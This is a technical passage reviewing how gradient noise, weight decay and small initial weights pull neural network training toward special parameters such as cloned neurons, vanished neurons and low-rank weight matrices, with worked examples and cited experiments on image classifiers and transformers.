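η > −2 E[h] / E[h²].

The numerator measures how strongly the full loss curves downwards, and the denominator measures the size of the curvature on individual batches. In the example with p and q, h is 4 or −6, so E[h] = −1 and E[h²] = 26. The approximation gives a threshold of 0.077, close to the exact value of 1/12, or 0.083. Under the exact condition, the saddle attracts only for step sizes between 1/12 and 1/3. Above 1/3, the steps overshoot so far that the difference grows again.

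Theories that track the average distance do not capture this effect. Ziyin and colleagues prove that for almost every starting point near a saddle, the average distance does not converge to zero, because rare runs that move far away dominate the average. In the example too, the average difference grows by a factor of 1.125 per step while a typical difference shrinks.

They tested the prediction on a single-neuron network with the smooth activation function swish, trained on 100 noisy examples. The loss had two minima and a saddle at the origin, where both weights are zero. Starting from either minimum, training moved to the saddle when the step size was larger and diverged when it was larger still. The saddle generalised much better than the flatter minimum and slightly worse than the sharper one.

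In larger networks, with 200 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs, they varied the step size and the amount of noise in the data and computed the rank of the second weight matrix after training. Low rank appeared about where the theory predicted, both without an activation function and with tanh. The prediction treats the directions in parameter space as independent, which is an approximation. The theory also implies that larger batches make convergence to low rank harder.

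Ziyin and colleagues add that most networks start near a Type-II saddle, because standard initial weights are small and the all-zero parameter is such a saddle unless it is a minimum. Strong noise could therefore stop training from getting started, and the network would stay near the special parameter where it began. They suggest this may be why training a transformer usually begins with a small step size that increases gradually.

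### Noise in several directions

Two neurons with n inputs and m outputs can differ in n + m + 1 numbers, so the distance between them depends on noise in many directions. Noise along the line to the invariant set lowers the typical distance, as before, but noise at right angles to this line raises it, because a sideways step leads farther from the set.

If the noise has the same strength ζθ in each of k directions, where θ is the distance from the set, log θ drifts at the rate

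μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2.

When gradient noise is equal in all directions leading away from the special set, it pulls training toward the set if there is one such direction, has no effect on the drift if there are two, and pushes training away if there are three or more. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) also concludes that such noise traps training by itself only when there is one direction. With more than one, the slope of the loss or weight decay has to supply the inward pull.

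The strength of SGD noise usually varies greatly between directions. If each batch multiplies the entire difference between two neurons by one random number, the drift is again μ − ζ²/2, however many weights the neurons have. Whether noise favours clones therefore depends on how the noise is distributed across directions as well as on its overall strength, and that distribution depends on the data and the architecture.

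Chen and colleagues prove a condition for the general case that compares the curvature of the loss with both kinds of noise. The condition is sufficient for a set to attract training but not necessary, so a set that fails it may still attract training. Ziyin and colleagues use the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which the logarithm of the distance from the saddle grows. Close to the saddle, where the updates are nearly linear, training converges to it if the exponent is negative and does not if the exponent is positive. Simulation can estimate the exponent, but calculating it from the data is usually hard.

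### When noise removes a neuron

Chen and colleagues derive an explicit threshold for the network f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), whose only neuron disappears when both weights are zero. They assume σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0, and they train with *label noise*, which adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation ζ to the correct outputs throughout training. The point where both weights are zero attracts if

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σ xy| / Σ x².

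The right-hand side is the absolute value of the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, so it measures the signal in the data. Enough noise therefore makes the origin in parameter space attractive even when it is a saddle.

For tanh and data with slope 1, the condition is ηζ² > 2. With a step size of 0.1, the label noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5 to meet this condition. If the inputs have standard deviation 1, that is several times the standard deviation of the outputs. A neuron that captures a strong pattern is therefore safe under moderate noise, but the risk grows as the pattern gets weaker.

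In simulations of 1,000 networks with 32 examples, the share of networks whose weights lay within 0.01 of the origin changed abruptly near the predicted threshold. Nearly all the networks started within this distance, because the initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The experiment therefore shows when noise keeps a neuron from growing, but gives little evidence about whether noise can remove one that has already grown.

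In a separate simulation, Chen and colleagues trained two neurons with label noise and found that their weights became identical over time. Larger steps and stronger noise sped this up, but beyond a critical level the neurons no longer merged. Chen and colleagues offer this case as an illustration and do not derive a threshold for it.

### Near-identical neurons in image networks

The main evidence from larger networks comes from two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They looked for clones after training VGG-16 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 for a million, and found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights in several layers of both networks.

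Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, and the invariant set requires both to match. In layers with few clones, the relative distances between neurons stayed close to 2, as for perpendicular vectors. In layers with many clones, the distribution of distances developed a peak near 0 during training, so the clones were not left over from the initial weights.

To count the distinct neurons in a layer, Chen and colleagues first excluded vanished neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. Among the rest, they counted neurons as identical if their combined incoming and outgoing weights differed by less than 10% of their norms.

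The cluster plots group neurons whose relative distance is below 0.1. This distance uses squared lengths, so two vectors of equal length can differ by up to 32% of that length and still be grouped. Chance would almost never produce such a match, but merging the neurons could noticeably change the network's outputs.

Larger learning rates (step sizes) usually left fewer distinct neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the share of distinct neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. In ResNet-18, the share rose and fell from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to the network's skip connections, which add the output of one layer to that of a later one. Two neurons must therefore match in both layers to form an invariant set.

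Batch size had no such clear effect. The theory predicts that halving the batch size should act like doubling the learning rate, but the number of distinct neurons changed in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happened because their theory leaves out two features of real training, drawing examples without replacement and randomly altering the images. As it stands, the result is evidence against the simple form of the theory.

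The learning-rate experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay, because a larger learning rate increases both. All these networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries over part of each step to the next and makes steady movement ten times as fast. At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient from the data would shrink by a factor of e⁵⁰ over 100,000 steps. At 0.01, it would shrink by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

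Another experiment randomly changed some of the labels in each batch while keeping the learning rate and the number of steps fixed. More label noise left fewer distinct neurons. This is better evidence for the role of noise, since the amount of weight decay was constant. But random labels also weaken the average signal in the data, so weight decay can overcome it more easily. A comparison without weight decay would be more decisive.

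In networks with many outputs, splitting a neuron into clones usually produces a saddle, but enough noise of the right shape can make such a saddle attractive. Noise could therefore explain the clones in these classifiers.

Ramachandran and Sra studied a transformer, a type of network that Chen and colleagues did not test. It was learning modular arithmetic with AdamW, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately. They derived a condition under which two interchangeable neurons stay close to each other and measured its terms during training. With dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, the condition held at 50% to 62% of the checkpoints, and neurons moved towards each other at 63% to 74%. Periodic instabilities interrupted these phases and restarted the process, so any trapping in this network was intermittent. Weight decay also contributed to the neurons' movement towards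 each other. In a much smaller model, neurons that had merged under label noise separated again after the task changed.

### Effects on generalisation

Chen and colleagues argue that this attraction helps networks generalise, because it removes capacity that would otherwise fit noise in the data. Their theory concerns a linear network with two layers that learns from noisy outputs of a simpler linear network. Under strong assumptions about the inputs, the noise and the initial weights, learning splits into independent patterns. Each pattern i has a signal strength sᵢ in the data, and the network's response to it starts near zero and grows or shrinks at the typical rate

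2sᵢ − ηζ².

The network's responses to patterns with sᵢ below ηζ²/2 therefore collapse. If ηζ² = 1, the response to a pattern of strength 0.9 grows at first at a rate of 0.8, while the response to one of strength 0.3 shrinks at a rate of 0.4. After 50 units of time, the weaker response has fallen by a factor of e²⁰. If the learning rate then drops tenfold, so that ηζ² = 0.1, this response starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 but needs 40 units of time to regain its original size. If training stops before then, the network has in effect failed to learn the weaker pattern.

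Chen and colleagues simulated networks with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and only eight true patterns to learn. The networks trained for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then for 10,000 more at a tenth of that rate. Networks with more gradient noise ended with lower test error. This benefit depends on the weak patterns being mostly noise, as they were here, because a real but weak pattern would disappear in the same way.

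The same account predicts that image networks benefit from a long period at a high learning rate. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but lowering the rate later still gave higher final accuracy, and networks trained for longer at the high rate had fewer distinct neurons. These results fit the theory but do not show that having fewer distinct neurons caused the improvement, because the extra training may have changed the network in other ways, such as through more weight decay.

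Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum. When many labels were random, the networks generalised best at learning rates close to the point where they began to collapse.

### When SGD rarely sees the examples that separate neurons

In the results above, small enough steps make the noise too weak to hold training at a saddle. Zhao and colleagues prove that SGD can also stay near clones if it almost never samples the examples that would separate them.

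Their network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons without biases, and one output:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂ · x).

The inputs are uniformly distributed over a disk of radius 2. During pretraining, the network learns ReLU(x₁), which a single neuron can compute. It then has to learn ‖x‖, the input's distance from the centre, for which the two neurons should point in opposite directions. Both tasks use weight decay of strength λ, which is 0.05 in the main simulations. Time is the number of steps times the step size.

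Pretraining turns the two neurons toward the same direction, and under gradient flow the angle δ between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−λT), where T is the pretraining time. On the new task, two neurons with exactly proportional weights have an error of at least 0.59, whereas gradient flow reaches about 0.19 by separating the neurons. Zhao and colleagues count a network as recovered once its error falls to 0.4.

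Two ReLU neurons separated by a small angle δ switch on for the same inputs, except in two thin wedges of the disk that contain a fraction δ/π of the inputs. For any input outside the wedges, SGD applies the same linear update to both neurons. On average, these shared updates shrink the difference between the neurons at rate λ = 0.05. Inputs in the wedges push the neurons apart at an average rate of 2/π, or about 0.637. Gradient flow averages over all inputs, so it separates the neurons at a net rate of about 0.587. SGD pushes them apart only when it samples an input from a wedge.

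With batches of b examples and steps of size η, SGD samples b/η examples per unit of time. If the angle starts at δ and shrinks as e^(−λt), the expected number of examples from the wedges over all future time is

(b/η) ∫₀^∞ (δ/π) e^(−λt) dt = bδ/(πλη).

This number is finite, however long training lasts, because the wedges shrink during training. Zhao and colleagues call bδ/η the *disagreement budget*. If every sampled disagreement led to recovery, the probability of recovery would be about 1 − e^(−bδ/(πλη)). For δ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, this gives 6% with one example per batch and 98% with 64. In simulations, 8% and 94% of the runs recovered, respectively.

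Increasing the batch size can therefore help when training longer does not. In five settings where training continued to time 450, no run recovered after about time 112.

Zhao and colleagues also pretrained 64 networks with SGD, then trained copies of each further with SGD and with gradient descent on the full input distribution. The step size was 0.001 and the batch size was 16. The table shows how many recovered within 200 units of time.

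| Pretraining time | SGD | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

In one run with a pretraining time of 400, the angle was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. For this angle, the formula above gives an expected total of only about 0.002 disagreements sampled by SGD in all future training. Gradient descent recovered after about 34 units of time, but four runs of SGD did not.

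According to the theorem, once pretraining lasts longer than a multiple of log(b/η), SGD fails with high probability for a time of order e^(c/η), where c is a positive constant. Gradient flow recovers after about 0.085T. The guarantee for SGD is limited to exponential time because the proof cannot forever rule out rare fluctuations in the size and balance of the weights.

This is consistent with the standard result that SGD follows gradient flow when its steps are small. For any fixed pretraining time, SGD recovers if its steps are small enough. It fails to recover when pretraining gets longer as the steps get smaller, so that the angle shrinks faster than η/b.

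Two controls support this explanation. Without weight decay on the new task, the angle shrank only slowly, and more runs kept recovering as training continued. Zhao and colleagues also added independent random noise to each neuron after every step, which supplies a constant push apart that ordinary SGD lacks when the neurons are almost clones. By time 1,000, 4% of runs had recovered without this noise, compared with 23%, 89% and 100% at noise scales of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Adding the same noise to both neurons raised recovery to only 10% at the largest scale.

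The proof covers only a set of starting weights that a Gaussian draw lands in just over 1% of the time, and it relies on the inputs being distributed the same way in every direction. With smooth activation functions, the wedges become bands in which the neurons' responses differ gradually, and Zhao and colleagues leave that case open. In a wider network, other neurons might learn the new task even if one pair stayed together, so the theorem does not by itself explain why larger networks sometimes lose the ability to learn new tasks.

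## How weight decay can make a special network the best solution

Unlike gradient noise, weight decay changes the function that training minimises, and this can make a special parameter the minimum. In some architectures this happens for a whole range of datasets, so a randomly chosen dataset has a special best solution with positive probability.

### Two weights in series

The smallest example is a network f(x) = abx that should learn the slope s. With suitably scaled data, training with weight decay minimises

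½(ab − s)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

The factor ½ in the penalty makes its gradient λ times the weights. Because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, with equality when the two weights have the same size. Among all pairs of weights with product p, the lowest penalty is therefore λ|p|, and the problem becomes

minimise ½(p − s)² + λ|p|.

For positive p, the derivative is p − s + λ, so if s is positive, the best product is max(s − λ, 0). Reversing the sign of s reverses the sign of the best product. Statisticians call this rule *soft thresholding*. With λ = 0.3, a target of 1 gives a product of 0.7, and both weights have size 0.837. A target of 0.2 gives a product of 0, and both weights are exactly zero because any other pair with that product would have a higher penalty.

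For a single weight w, the minimum of ½(w − s)² + (λ/2)w² is at w = s/(1 + λ), which is zero only if s is zero. Near zero, the penalty λw²/2 is much smaller than the improvement in fit, which is about sw. For a product p of two weights, the penalty and the improvement are both proportional to p, so the penalty is larger whenever λ exceeds s.

If s varies between datasets with a standard Gaussian distribution and λ = 0.1, about 8% of datasets have a target between −0.1 and 0.1. All of these have their minimum at a = b = 0, a point of codimension 2 in the plane of weights. With a single weight, the best solution has a probability density, so it is zero with probability zero. Finite training still does not reach (0, 0) exactly, because the map from datasets to minimisers sends a whole interval of targets to one point, which a non-singular update cannot do.

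The origin is a critical point of this loss for every s. The curvature there is λ − s along the direction (1, 1) and λ + s along (1, −1). Without decay (λ = 0), the origin is therefore a saddle for every non-zero target s, but it becomes a minimum once λ exceeds |s|.

### Low-rank matrices

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, study the same penalty when a network multiplies two weight matrices, A and Bᵀ. Half the sum of all squared entries of A and B is at least the *nuclear norm* of ABᵀ (the sum of its singular values). The two are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, which holds at every stationary point of the penalised loss. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the local minima of this loss correspond to those of a loss that penalises the nuclear norm directly, restricted to matrices that ABᵀ can form.

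In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, soft thresholding acts on each singular value of the target separately. The table shows the result for a 5 × 5 target with λ = 0.5, assuming a wide enough hidden layer.

| | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 5 |
| Product of two matrices | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Single matrix | 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 | 5 |

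The 5 × 5 matrices of rank 3 form a set of codimension 4, so a random target almost never has rank 3. But every target with exactly two singular values below λ leads to a rank-3 solution.

Weight decay can also limit the rank of a single matrix W inside a network. At a stationary point, λW equals minus the gradient of the loss with respect to W. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a rank-1 matrix to this gradient, so the rank of W cannot exceed the number of examples. This limit matters for small datasets but not for language models, which train on billions of tokens. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, show a low-rank bias at stationary points of deep networks trained with weight decay. They also show that, because of this bias, two networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs can be merged by adding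 their weights, and the merged network performs as well as each original network on that network's data.

### The mirror-symmetry theorem

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) generalises these examples to any loss with a *mirror symmetry*, a reflection of parameter space that leaves the loss L unchanged. The points that the reflection does not move form the symmetric subspace.

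Let θ be a parameter at distance d from this subspace, and let u be the nearest point on it. The line from u to θ is perpendicular to the subspace, which passes through the origin, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ‖² = ‖u‖² + d².

Moving from θ to u therefore always lowers the penalty, by λd²/2. It lowers the penalised loss as well if

λ > 2[L(u) − L(θ)]/d².

The argument requires the mirror to pass through the origin. Otherwise, the point on the mirror nearest to θ can have a larger norm than θ. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) note in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* that the common symmetries of neural networks all meet this condition, and they deliberately break it with small random offsets.

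The threshold depends on θ, and exceeding it does not make u the best solution. In the two-weight example with s = 1 and λ = 0.6, the penalised loss is 0.6 at the perfect fit a = b = 1 and 0.5 at the origin, but its minimum is 0.42, where ab = 0.4.

A stronger part of the theorem gives a decay coefficient above which all minima are symmetric. If the curvature of L is never below −c and λ is greater than c, the penalised loss curves upwards everywhere and has only one minimum. The mirror image of a minimum is also a minimum, so the only minimum must be its own mirror image.

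This guarantee often requires too much weight decay to be useful. In the two-weight example, no such c exists for the whole plane, because the curvature at a = b = x along (1, −1) is s − x², which is negative for large enough x. Ziyin notes that a bound does exist on any bounded region. But every hidden neuron in a tanh network has a sign-reversal symmetry, so decay strong enough for the guarantee would set all the hidden neurons to zero, and the network would compute a constant.

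The local threshold is more relevant to training. The point with the lowest penalised loss within the symmetric subspace is a local minimum of the full penalised loss if λ exceeds κ, where −κ is the most negative curvature of L at that point in directions perpendicular to the subspace. For the function (p + q − 2)² + c(p − q)² with c = −0.25, κ is 1, so a decay of 1.2 gives a minimum with equal weights, at p = q ≈ 0.77. With c = 0, the function depends only on the sum of the weights, and any positive decay makes them equal, as in Musat's two-weight model.

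### Swaps, rescalings and rotations

The structure that weight decay favours depends on the symmetry.

| Symmetry | Move onto the symmetric subspace | Reduction in ‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two neurons with weights θ₁ and θ₂ | Give both neurons the average (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 | ½‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² |
| Rescaling u by ρ and w by 1/ρ | Set u and w to zero | ‖u‖² + ‖w‖² |
| Rotating the hidden space between matrices U and W | Remove one hidden direction n from both | ‖Un‖² + ‖nᵀW‖² |

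When swapping two neurons leaves the loss unchanged, weight decay can favour making them identical. Replacing both neurons' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with their average lowers the total loss, including the weight decay penalty, if the weight decay strength λ is greater than 4ΔL/‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². Here ΔL is the resulting increase in the loss without the penalty. For example, if the weights are a distance of 2 apart and averaging them raises that loss by 0.1, λ must be greater than 0.1.

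For some pairs of ReLU neurons the threshold is zero, so any positive weight decay favours clones. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, the penalty is λ Σ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖, where aᵢ is the outgoing weight and wᵢ contains the incoming weights and the bias. Suppose two neurons with positive outgoing weights are active on the same training examples. Their combined output on those examples depends only on the vector a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Pointing both neurons along this vector keeps the fit and reduces the penalty, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. For example, if a₁w₁ = (1, 0) and a₂w₂ = (0, 1), the total length falls from 2 to about 1.41. The penalty is the same however the clones divide the output between them.

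Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the outputs of neurons in the penultimate layer on 2,000 test images. With a decay coefficient of 0.001, the neurons formed blocks with strongly correlated outputs, which were rare without decay. This fits the theorem, but neurons can have correlated outputs without having equal weights, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the weights would be.

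**Rescaling** favours zeros. In another experiment, Ziyin replaced every weight of ResNet-18 with a product of two weights. With a decay coefficient of 0.0005, both versions reached about 93% test accuracy, but many of the modified network's weights were smaller than 10⁻⁶ in magnitude, and setting these to zero had no discernible effect on performance. Ziyin's theorem allows ρ to be negative, whereas ReLU neurons permit only positive rescaling. The balancing argument still applies to them, so a ReLU neuron also shrinks to zero if its output correlates too weakly with the remaining errors.

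With weight decay, rotation symmetry favours low-rank matrices. If a network uses the matrices U and W only through their product UW, rotating the columns of U and the rows of W together leaves its output unchanged. Each hidden direction therefore has its own mirror symmetry, and removing a direction lowers the rank by one. An activation function between the matrices usually breaks the rotation symmetry, but attention layers have it. In small transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input, Ziyin found that stronger decay lowered the ranks of the query and key matrices. The two ranks fell together within a layer but not across layers, as expected from the symmetry.

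Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that the loss and return of such symmetries explain how networks learn in stages. The mirror-symmetry theorem alone does not establish this, because it covers which solutions weight decay favours but not when training moves between them.

### A special minimum need not be the best one

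With three weights a, b and c in series, the origin is a local minimum for any positive decay, because near zero the improvement in fit is proportional to abc and so is smaller than the penalty. With a target of 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalised loss is 0.5 at the origin and about 0.145 at the best solution, where each weight is about 0.96. Gradient flow still takes the weights to zero if all three start equal and below about 0.1. So whether training ends at a special network can depend on the starting weights as well as the decay coefficient.

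### Decay in AdamW

The theorems above add a penalty to the loss. Most language models instead train with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size and then shrinks the weight separately. Every step changes a weight w by

−η[m/(√v + ε) + λw],

where m is an average of recent gradients, v an average of their squares, and ε a small constant. Kobayashi and colleagues work out where this process can come to rest. If the gradient settles at a fixed value g and λ|w| is small, then g ≈ −ελw, as for an ordinary penalty with coefficient ελ. With the common values λ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this coefficient is only 10⁻⁹.

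In practice, gradients vary between batches, so √v stays much larger than ε. The same balance then gives an effective coefficient of roughly λ√v, which differs between weights and changes during training. A decay coefficient of 0.1 in AdamW therefore does not mean that singular values below 0.1 vanish.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the total effect of decay also depends on the learning-rate schedule, because each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Over 100,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of about 20 if λ is 0.1 and about 10¹³ if λ is 1.

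### What finite training reaches

In the two-weight example with s = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the sum a + b shrinks as e^(−0.1t) near the origin. It falls below 1% of its starting value after about 46 units of time but never reaches zero. With s = 0.29, the same reduction takes ten times as long. For matrices, Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the difference AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks as e^(−2λt) under gradient flow, in suitable units of time. If the weights stay bounded, the penalty therefore begins to act like a nuclear norm long before training converges.

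In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed this process in a ReLU network with one input and 200 hidden neurons. The network had large initial weights and learned from four examples of a function that two neurons can compute. The fit to the data was best at epoch 447, when the neurons' incoming weights still pointed in many directions. The neurons' sizes settled at around epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the neurons had gathered into tight groups. The error on new inputs fell long after the network had fitted the examples.

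Decay pulls each neuron straight towards zero, so it cannot turn the neuron by itself. But it also keeps the network's outputs slightly away from their targets, and the remaining errors turn the neurons. As the weights shrink, these errors grow. Each active neuron turns towards a direction in which its output would best reduce them, and for n examples Xu and colleagues prove that there are at most 4n candidate directions. Once the neurons' sizes have settled, small angles within a group shrink at a rate of about λ. (The same contraction helps to keep aligned neurons together under SGD.)

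The proof assumes that the neurons are already close to a slowly moving direction and have balanced weights. In further experiments, the networks kept more directions than the target function needed, so decay made many neurons nearly redundant but did not produce the smallest possible network. After any finite amount of training, active neurons in a group still differ slightly, and dead neurons still have small nonzero weights.

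### Rank in transformers

An attention layer multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix to decide which tokens to relate, and a value matrix by a projection matrix to pass information between them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and estimated the rank of each product by counting how many singular values made up 95% of their total. This count fell as the weight decay coefficient rose, and was noticeably lower at the common setting of 0.1 than with no decay. Of the five coefficients they tried for the attention layers, 0.1 also gave the best predictions, whatever the decay in the other layers. Rank fell similarly in a vision transformer.

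In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the paired matrices had nearly equal row norms, and the penalty on them almost matched the nuclear norm of their product. This suggests that weight decay acted on the product as the theory describes, but it does not show how far the product's rank fell.

Newer experiments found a much weaker effect at the default setting. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, both products stayed close to the highest rank that their sizes allow. A coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product collapsed only above 1.0, and performance dropped sharply at the same point.

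Stronger decay can still be useful. Among models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, those trained with a decay of 1.0 performed best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. At 140 tokens per parameter, the best decay was 0.3. Han and colleagues conjecture that lower rank contributes to this benefit. However, stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made it easier for a linear classifier to extract information from the models, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of rank.

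Xu and colleagues saw the rows of the query and key matrices align in a small transformer trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0.8. That coefficient is also well above the default, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary language model training.

Penalising the nuclear norm of each weight matrix directly has a larger effect. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compares this penalty with ordinary weight decay in LLaMA models. Ordinary decay multiplies all singular values of a matrix by the same factor, whereas the nuclear-norm penalty subtracts about the same amount from each. If a 4% rise in validation loss is allowed, a 500-million-parameter model can be compressed 1.89-fold after training with the nuclear-norm penalty, compared with 1.14-fold after ordinary decay. A version of the method that sets small singular values exactly to zero reached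 a similar effective rank, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, but ended with a higher validation loss.

The effective rank also depends on the optimiser. With the same ordinary weight decay of 0.1, Andriianov and colleagues found higher effective ranks with Muon and SOAP than with the other optimisers they tested. Developers have increasingly chosen Muon over AdamW since 2025, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, so results from AdamW may overstate how much weight decay lowers rank in newer models.

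## How small initial weights make neurons alike, and when they do not

Gradient flow can make neurons alike even without gradient noise or weight decay if the weights start close to zero. Tiny weights grow faster in some directions than in others, and the fastest-growing direction can dominate before the network's output has changed noticeably.

### Learning the strongest pattern first

The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how this growth works. Without a penalty, its loss for a target slope s is ½(ab − s)², and gradient flow gives

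da/dt = (s − ab)b and db/dt = (s − ab)a.

If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab changes at the rate

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(s − p) = 2p(s − p).

Wider two-layer linear networks obey the same equation for each singular value of the product of their weight matrices. This holds exactly if the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal scale, and if the two matrices start with equal singular values along the target's singular directions. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the solution for a starting value α:

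p(t) = αs / (α + (s − α)e^(−2st)).

While p is tiny, it grows in proportion to e^(2st), and it reaches half its target at about t = log(s/α)/(2s). A strong pattern therefore appears earlier than a weak one. The table shows two patterns with strengths 2 and 1 that both start at α = 10⁻⁶.

| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 2.49 |
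| 5 | 1.99 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At time 5, the product of the weight matrices is within 0.022 of a rank-one matrix, and the loss has levelled off near 0.5. It has levelled off because the network is near a saddle point, which it leaves as the weak pattern grows.

Random starting weights give a similar result. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) considers Gaussian weights with a small standard deviation ε and two leading patterns with strengths s₁ > s₂. When the weights along the strongest pattern reach a size of about 1, those along the others are only of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). By then, the neurons' incoming weights all lie along nearly the same line, as do their outgoing weights, so a single linear neuron could almost replace them all.

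The gap between the patterns' strengths matters as much as the size of the initial weights. If s₂ is half of s₁, making the initial weights 100 times smaller brings the network ten times closer to rank one. If s₂ is 0.9 times s₁, the same change brings it only 1.6 times closer. Patterns of equal strength grow together, so there is no rank-one stage.

In the table, the final rank is 2 because the target has rank 2. The outcome is less obvious when the data do not fully determine the target, as when a network must fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Li and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow from infinitesimal initial weights is then greedy: it first finds a rank-one fit, and raises the rank by one only if that fit is not good enough. They also refute an earlier conjecture that gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm, the quantity that weight decay penalises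 in such networks.

When the initial weights are small but not zero, the result is only approximately low rank. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) used the standard method to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3. The factors were large enough to allow full rank, but the method found an approximately low-rank solution.

### Early alignment in ReLU networks

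In a ReLU network, neurons can turn towards shared directions while they are still tiny. Consider f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x), where one input is always 1 so that wⱼ includes the bias. At first the output is almost zero, so the error on each example is just −y. Gradient flow on the squared error then moves a neuron approximately as follows:

dw/dt = a D(w) and da/dt = w · D(w),

where D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the examples on which the neuron is active. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards D(w), and one with a negative outgoing weight turns away from it. D(w) changes only when an example switches the neuron on or off, so all neurons that are active on the same examples turn towards (or away from) the same vector.

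In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove that if the scale λ of the initial weights is small enough, almost all active neurons line up with a few directions before they grow. The rate at which neurons turn does not depend on λ, but they need a time of order log(1/λ) to reach a noticeable size. The theorem assumes a technical condition on the data and that each neuron's outgoing weight starts at least as large as its incoming weight vector. A few neurons can still take arbitrarily long to turn.

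Researchers call this gathering *condensation*, and it produces nearly identical neurons. A simulation in *Compressive Sensing* (2026) ended after 3,000 steps with neurons pointing in only three directions. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), the active neurons of a 50-neuron network gathered around two directions. Their weights then grew, the loss fell in two sharp steps, and the matrix of incoming weights ended up close to low rank.

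### From saddle to saddle

A network may repeat this process, adding one pattern or group of neurons at a time. Zhang and colleagues explain this *saddle-to-saddle* training using invariant sets and the critical points that a wide network inherits from narrower ones. If a training path leaves a saddle with one effective neuron near an invariant set with two, it tends to follow that set to its next critical point. In simulations of linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks, training paused at a function that a single unit (a neuron, filter or attention head) could compute, then reached a solution that needed two.

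The units do not always become alike. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, each head's size v grows roughly as dv/dt = v². The solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t), so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.004. The network then passes close to a special parameter at which all heads but one are zero.

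Zhang and colleagues used simulations to confirm predictions that follow from this difference. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values were then closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Giving all patterns the same strength removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in the attention network.

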